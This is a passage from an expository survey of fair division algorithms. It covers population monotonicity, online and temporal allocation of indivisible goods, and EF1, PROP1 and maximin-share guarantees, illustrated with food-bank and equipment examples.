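Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove in their 2017 paper that, even for a divisible good, no rule can be proportional, Pareto optimal and population monotone if each agent needs a single connected piece, such as an unbroken booking of a meeting room. Their compromise gives every agent a piece worth the same fraction of her value for the whole good and makes that fraction as large as possible. This rule is proportional and monotone but not always Pareto optimal, because another division may make one agent better off without harming anyone. No other division makes every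 agent better off.

### Valuations that restore monotonicity

For indivisible goods, the failure disappears if each good is worth 0 or 1 to each agent. Suksompong and Teh (2022) prove in *On Maximum Weighted Nash Welfare for Binary Valuations* that maximum Nash welfare is then population monotone, provided it breaks ties using a fixed order of agents and allocates only goods that somebody values.

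The tie-breaking condition is necessary. Suppose two agents share three tents, so one of them gets two. If a newcomer who wants no tents arrives and the rule now breaks the tie the other way, the agent who had one tent gains another.

Suppose a depot has three tents and one stove. Agent 1 values all four goods, agent 2 values only the tents, and agent 3 values only the stove.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
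|---|---|---|---|
| Before agent 3 joins | Stove, one tent | Two tents | – |
| After agent 3 joins | Two tents | One tent | Stove |

Agent 1 loses the stove and receives a tent from agent 2. Both goods are worth 1 to her, so the tent compensates her exactly, unlike in the four-good example. Two goods have moved, but only agent 2's value has changed.

The proof reverses this process. When agent 3 leaves, the other two still hold what the rule would choose for those three tents. Agent 3's goods are then handed out one at a time. Agent 1 takes the stove and passes a tent to agent 2. In general, each good that someone values starts a chain like this, in which the last agent gains 1 and everyone else keeps the same value. So nobody who stays is worse off at the end.

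In this binary setting, maximum Nash welfare coincides with leximin, the rule that makes the smallest value as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Brandl, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) strengthens the case for maximizing Nash welfare by showing that any rule with the following five properties must do so.

- It is EF1.
- No agent can gain by misreporting her preferences.
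- Relabelling the goods doesn't change anyone's value.
- It allocates every good that somebody values and no others.
- The allocation stays the same if an agent stops wanting a good she didn't receive.

Population monotonicity isn't on the list, but the rule has it too if it breaks ties in a fixed order.

The result extends to some non-additive valuations. A matroid-rank valuation is a submodular valuation under which each extra good adds either 0 or 1 to a bundle's value. For example, a student may approve two Monday classes and one Tuesday class but have time for only one class a day. Each class is worth 1 alone, the two Monday classes together are still worth 1, and all three are worth 2.

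Suksompong and Teh (2023) show in *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations* that maximum Nash welfare and other rules based on concave functions remain monotone for matroid-rank valuations, again with fixed tie-breaking. With these valuations, a class that a student approves may add nothing to her timetable, but following a shortest possible chain ensures that every student in the middle swaps one useful class for another.

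In 2021, Chakraborty and colleagues knew of no rule for general additive valuations that was EF1, Pareto optimal and population monotone. Round-Robin is not Pareto optimal, and maximum Nash welfare is not population monotone.

### From a monotone rule to an online procedure

An allocator who can't take goods back usually can't follow a monotone rule as the group grows. In the example with six pieces of equipment, team 1 already has the laptop when team 4 arrives. The theorem ensures that team 1 doesn't gain from the change, but making the change requires three teams to give something up.

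Suppose the allocator matches the rule's outcome after every arrival and never takes anything back. Agents already present can't lose, because they keep their goods, and monotonicity prevents them from gaining. The value of each agent's bundle is therefore fixed on arrival, and newcomers can receive only goods that nobody has taken. Serial dictatorship in order of arrival works this way and never moves a good, but if every team wants laptops, the first team takes them all. The same happens under any rule that always allocates every good that someone present values, because the first team is initially the only one there.

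An allocator who knows the final number of agents can instead aim for the outcome the rule would give the whole group, but she still needs to know what later agents want. With four teams, Round-Robin gives team 1 the camera and the scanner because team 4 wants the laptop most. If team 4 preferred the scanner, team 1 would get the laptop, so team 1 can't leave with the right second good until team 4 has arrived and picked.

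## A fixed group receiving goods one at a time

A food bank serves the same charities every week, but donations arrive one at a time and must be distributed before anyone knows what will come next. Researchers studied this item-arrival model earlier and more widely than the agent-arrival model. When a good arrives, the allocator sees its value to every agent and gives it to one of them permanently. Valuations are additive.

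A food bank can make up for a charity's missing Monday's milk by giving it Tuesday's, which a relief depot can't do for a household that has already left with too little. But the food bank doesn't yet know what a fair amount is, because that depends on the goods still to come. Suppose two charities have each received a crate worth 1 to both of them, so each has its full maximin share (MMS) of 1. If a third crate arrives, worth 2 to both, the maximin share rises to 2, because the crates can now be split into two bundles worth 2 each, with the new crate in one and the two old crates in the other. Whichever charity doesn't get the new crate then has half its share.

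### A trap with three donations

Being able to compensate agents later is not enough to guarantee EF1. Neoh, Peters and Teh (2026), in *Online Fair Division with Additional Information*, prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee any positive fraction of EF1, even with only two charities and three donations.

| Donation | Value to charity 1 | Value to charity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
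| Second | 100 | 0.01 |
| Third | 100 | 100 |

Suppose charity 1 gets the first donation. (If charity 2 gets it, the adversary exchanges the two columns.)

- If charity 1 also gets the second, nothing of value arrives afterwards. Charity 2 has nothing, and it values each of charity 1's two goods at 0.01 or more, so taking one away doesn't end the envy.
- If charity 2 gets the second and charity 1 the third, charity 2 values its own bundle at 0.01. It values charity 1's bundle at 1 even without the third donation.
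- If charity 2 gets both the second and the third, charity 1 has a good worth 1 and values the other bundle at 100 even without one of its goods.

Some charity always ends up with at most 1% of what EF1 requires, and the adversary can lower this figure by replacing 100 with a larger number. A fourth donation might restore EF1, but the adversary decides when donations stop. A food bank that knew all three donations in advance could satisfy EF1 by giving the second to charity 1 and the other two to charity 2.

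The trap depends on the charities disagreeing about the second donation. If all agents have the same valuation, the allocator can achieve EF1 by giving each good to the agent with the least valuable bundle. Any envy towards an agent then disappears if the last good she received is removed. The allocator can also achieve EF1 when every good is worth 0 or 1 to each agent, by giving each good to the agent with the fewest goods so far among those who like it. When agents arrive in turn, however, the allocator cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of EF1, even if all values are 0 or 1.

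PROP1 is slightly easier. *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division* (Neoh and Teh, 2026) proves that no rule can guarantee a fixed positive fraction of it against an adaptive adversary, even if each agent may count any fixed number of extra goods instead of one. But *Online Fair Division: Pushing the Frontier of Approximate Proportionality* (Du and Sun, 2026) gives a deterministic rule whose guarantee falls slowly, at order $1/\log m$ after $m$ goods for a fixed number of agents. The rule tracks how far each agent has fallen behind a target, relative to the most valuable good she has seen, and gives each new good to the agent for whom it most reduces a total penalty on these shortfalls. For two agents who arrive one after the other, the best fraction is only about $2/\sqrt m$.

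Du and Sun's upper limit is of order $\log\log m/\log m$, so little room for improvement remains in theory. With two agents, however, the explicit limit rules nothing out unless there are more than 200 billion goods.

### Letting average envy vanish

EF1 still can't be guaranteed when values are capped, because the adversary can divide every number in the example by 100, but a cap does limit how fast the absolute amount of envy can grow. Benade, Kazachkov and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time*, assume that every value lies between 0 and 1. They measure envy as the largest amount by which any agent values another's bundle above her own, and ask whether this amount divided by the number of goods $T$ tends to zero.

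Giving each good to an agent chosen uniformly at random makes envy grow more slowly than the number of goods. With $n$ agents, each good raises one agent's envy of another with probability $1/n$ and lowers it with probability $1/n$, so the envy follows a random walk. After $T$ goods, the largest envy is therefore of order $\sqrt{T/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. If two charities value every donation at 1, the one that has received less envies the other by about 80 on average after 10,000 donations and by about 800 after a million. Envy per donation falls from 0.008 to 0.0008.

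Benade and colleagues also found a deterministic rule with nearly the same bound. For each agent, the rule estimates the risk of large final envy if that agent receives the current good and all later goods go to random agents. It then gives the good to the agent with the lowest estimate. Simpler rules, such as giving each good to the most envious agent, can fail badly. No rule can do much better than random allocation against an adaptive adversary, who can force envy of order at least $(T/n)^{r/2}$ for every $r<1$.

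This lower bound also rules out an exact PROP1 guarantee for two agents, because if an agent values the other bundle at more than 2 above her own, adding a single good worth at most 1 can't bring her to half the total.

The food bank can reduce envy by waiting until the end of the day to allocate donations. If it allocates them in batches of $m$, it can keep envy to about $\sqrt{T/m}$, because it can make each batch nearly fair by itself.

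However, rules with vanishing envy can be very wasteful. Zeng and Psomas (2019), in *Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division*, show that for every such rule there is a sequence of goods for which a different allocation would make all $n$ agents almost $n$ times better off on average. This holds even if the adversary fixes the sequence in advance.

The conflict disappears when each good's values are drawn independently from a known distribution. Zeng and Psomas's rule is then Pareto optimal, and for every pair of agents, either any envy is within one good or, with high probability, there is no envy. If the agents' values are also drawn independently from one common distribution, envy can be kept below a constant with high probability, even if that distribution depends on $T$. *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy* (Halpern and colleagues, 2025) achieves this by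 giving each good to whoever values it most, then using roughly the last $\sqrt T\log T$ goods to remove the envy that has built up.

### Moving goods or holding them back

A university that shares microscopes among its departments can move old ones between departments when new ones arrive. *Achieving a Fairer Future by Changing the Past* (He, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) studies how many moves are needed to keep the allocation EF1 after every arrival. With two agents, $T$ moves are always enough for $T$ goods, and some sequences require at least $T/6$.

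The method first divides the goods as if the agents could share them. Each agent gets half of every new good, which leaves both with at least half their total value. If two goods are now shared, the agents trade fractions, without either losing value, until at most one good is shared. For example, if agent 1 prefers the old good and agent 2 the new one, they can trade halves and own one each. In the actual allocation, any good still shared goes to whoever has the larger part, so the other agent's envy is never more than the value of that good. When the next good arrives, only the previously shared good can change hands.

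For three or more agents, He and colleagues found a rule that needs at most order $T^{3/2}$ moves. Some instances require at least order $T$ moves, even if the allocator knows all the values in advance.

A food bank with a storeroom can delay some decisions instead. In *Online Fair Division Meets Reordering Buffers*, Amanatidis, Giaconi and colleagues (2026) show that space for $(n-1)k$ goods is enough to keep the allocation EF1 at every step if each agent uses at most $k$ different values. For five charities that rate donations from one to three stars, space for 12 donations is enough, however many arrive.

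For two agents, this follows from the pigeonhole principle. When the storeroom holds $k$ goods and another arrives, agent 1 must value two of the $k+1$ goods equally. Agent 2 takes her favourite of these two and agent 1 takes the other, which creates no envy. For larger groups, the rule similarly finds a set of goods to hand out, one to each agent. If the allocator may hand out several goods at once, no smaller storeroom always works.

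Seeing future goods helps an allocator much less than being able to delay assignments. Amanatidis, Giaconi and colleagues prove that an allocator who sees the next $k-3$ goods but must still assign each one on arrival can't guarantee any fixed fraction of EF1 at every step, even for two agents. If each good is worth many times the one before, the allocator has to alternate between the agents, and the adversary can choose the goods just beyond the last one in view so that the guarantee fails.

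### Knowing something about later donations

Knowing a few numbers about the future can be enough for an allocator to provide a useful guarantee. The following table shows what she can achieve if she knows one kind of information about every agent but not when the goods will arrive.

| Known for each agent | Two agents | Three or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value of a single good | 19/30 of PROP1 | 19/30 of PROP1 |
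| Total value of all goods | EF1, half of MMS | PROP1, but no positive fraction of EF1 or MMS |
| Maximin share | 59% of MMS | About $1/\ln n$ of MMS for large $n$ |
| Every value, without the order | EF1 or full MMS | PROP1 or 7/9 of MMS |

The first row shows Neoh and Teh's result. Du and Sun guarantee slightly less, 1/2 of PROP1, but their rule can be made to keep its logarithmic guarantee when the predictions are wrong.

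For total values, Neoh and colleagues scale each agent's total to 1 and give each good to the agent who values it most among those who still need goods. With two agents, an agent no longer needs goods once her bundle plus half the best good outside it is worth at least 1/2. If $a$ is the value of her bundle and $g$ the value of that best good, then

$$a+\frac g2\ge\frac12\quad\text{means}\quad a\ge(1-a)-g,$$

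which is exactly EF1, because the other bundle is worth $1-a$ to her. In the three-donation example, the totals are 201 and about 101. The first donation is a larger part of charity 2's total, so charity 2 gets it. Charity 1 gets the other two, and the allocation is EF1. The totals can be approximate. If the allocator knows only that a total lies between 90 and 100, she can still guarantee that agent 9/10 of PROP1.

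An allocator who knows every value but not the order in which goods will arrive can use ordered instances, which don't help when agents arrive one at a time. As in the static problem, a fair division of the imaginary goods in the ordered instance determines the order in which agents pick. When a real good arrives, the allocator simulates the remaining picks, using the sorted values for goods still to come, and gives the real good to the agent who would pick it.

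Suppose agent 1 will value three goods at 7, 4 and 1, agent 2 will value them at 6, 5 and 1, and the picking order is 1, 2, 1. The first good to arrive is worth 1 to agent 1 and 6 to agent 2. In the simulation, agent 1 first picks the imaginary good worth 7 to her, and agent 2 then picks the real good, so agent 2 gets it. Agent 1 gets the next two goods. Their bundles are worth 11 to agent 1 and 6 to agent 2, compared with 8 and 5 in the imaginary division.

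This method carries over any guarantee that sets a minimum value for each agent's bundle, but not EF1, which compares bundles. Neoh and colleagues could not determine whether EF1 is possible for three or more agents with this information, and they conjecture that it isn't.

Maximin shares fall between these extremes and give the allocator one number to aim for per agent. Berlin and colleagues set each agent's target at a fraction of her share. If a new good would bring one or more agents up to their targets, the first of them on a fixed list gets it. Otherwise, it goes to the agent still below her target for whom its value, multiplied by a weight, is largest. Agents lower on the list have larger weights to make up for their lower priority.

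The best guarantee for large $n$ is close to $1/H_n$, where

$$H_n=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n\approx\ln n.$$

With ten agents, the rule guarantees each agent 29% of their maximin share (MMS), and no rule can guarantee more than 34%, even if it is also given every agent's total value. For two agents, the upper limit is 63%. If estimates of the shares may be off by 10%, the guarantee falls by about 19%.

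### Lotteries when the sequence is fixed

A food bank that knows nothing about later donations can also randomize its allocations, provided an oblivious adversary fixes the sequence of donations in advance. Cohen and colleagues found that randomizing works much better for proportionality than for EF1 or MMS.

If each good goes to a random agent, all $n$ agents get a fraction of PROP1 of order $1/\log(n/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This rule ignores what agents have already received. Cohen and colleagues' rule, Deficit Allocation, favours agents who have received little relative to their shares and improves the fraction to order $1/\log\log(n/\delta)$. With 100 agents and a failure rate of 1%, the logarithm is about 9 and the double logarithm about 2, although constants also matter. Unlike the best deterministic guarantee, this guarantee doesn't weaken as more goods arrive.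 If every good is small enough compared with each agent's proportional share, a variant gives everyone almost the whole share.

The three-donation trap shows why EF1 is harder. The adversary guesses which charity will get the first donation, then whether the same charity will get the second, and stops or continues accordingly. Each guess has two options, one of which is right with probability at least 1/2, so at least one of the four possible plans makes the lottery fail with probability 1/4 or more. In larger groups, the chance of success can be exponentially small even when there are only a few goods per agent and the allocator knows how many goods will come.

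On some sequences of goods, the chance of giving every agent a positive fraction of their MMS is at most 5/6, however small the fraction. Lowering the target therefore doesn't help, unlike when additive agents arrive one at a time. Relaxing the test for envy does help, because if each good goes to a random agent among those who want it, removing on the order of $\log(n/\delta)$ goods from an envied bundle is very likely to eliminate nearly all the envy.

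### Fairness at every step

An allocator who knows every future good and its arrival date could plan a fair final allocation, but a department that will get its microscope in year five may object to four years without one. Temporal fair division therefore requires a plan that is fair after every arrival, without moving any good later. For MMS, such a plan may not exist even when valuations are identical. In the example with crates worth 1, 1 and 2, each charity must get one of the first two crates, so the charity that doesn't get the third ends up with half its MMS.

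With two agents, an allocator who plans before any goods arrive can always achieve EF1 at every step. A plan by He and colleagues gives each good to an agent the other doesn't envy, and starts a new stretch whenever neither agent envies the other. If both come to envy each other within a stretch, the plan swaps all the goods in that stretch. For example, agent 1 may value a fridge at 3 and a freezer at 2, while agent 2 values them at 1 and 4. If the plan first gives agent 2 the fridge and agent 1 the freezer, the swap gives each agent the good they prefer. The allocator makes the swap while planning, so no goods change hands after they arrive.

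With three agents, a swap between two of them may make the third envious. Suppose each has five identical crates. Agent 1 received four before the current stretch and one during it, and agent 2 received one before and four during it. Swapping the recent crates leaves agent 1 with eight and agent 2 with two. If agent 3 values all the crates equally, she prefers agent 1's crates to her own five, even after one is removed from agent 1's eight.

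Some sequences of goods have no allocation that stays EF1 at every step. He et al. constructed one with 23 goods and three agents. In *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, Elkind, Lam et al. (2024) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given sequence has such an allocation. They also show that one always exists in some special cases, such as when there are only two kinds of goods or every value is 0 or 1.

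Even for two agents, EF1 at every step can be incompatible with Pareto optimality. Suppose two tents arrive, followed by two stoves. Agent 1 values each tent at 3 and each stove at 2, and agent 2 values each tent at 2 and each stove at 3. After the tents arrive, EF1 requires each agent to have one. If agent 1 later gets a stove, both agents would gain by trading it for agent 2's tent. If agent 2 gets both stoves, EF1 fails, because agent 1 values its own bundle at 3 and agent 2's bundle at 4 even without the tent.

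When several goods arrive each day, the allocator may settle for fairness within each day and at the end. *Temporal Fair Division* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2024) shows that an allocation can always be EF1 within each day and PROP1 overall. For two agents, it can be EF1 both within each day and over everything received up to that day.

### Using goods later

Temporal fair division usually assumes that agents use goods as soon as the goods arrive. That suits fresh food or an hour of computing time, but an office can often assign a student job a few weeks after it becomes available. Choi and Li (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling*, let the allocator schedule each good within a limited number of rounds. This restricts how long each good can wait, unlike a storeroom, which restricts the number of goods waiting.

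If the same goods arrive every day, a scheduling window of at least $n/2$ rounds is enough for EF1 at every step, so three rounds are enough for six agents. Without scheduling, EF1 can be achieved over two such days by having the agents take turns in one order on the first day and in the reverse order on the second. Nobody knows whether it is always possible without scheduling for more than two identical days.

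For goods that differ from day to day, the known guarantee requires a window of half the period, or 26 weeks for a year of weekly deliveries. Choi and Li also show that scheduling can't always secure, at every step, either everyone's full MMS or a stricter form of EF1 in which removing any good from the envied bundle, not just the most valuable one, must end the envy.
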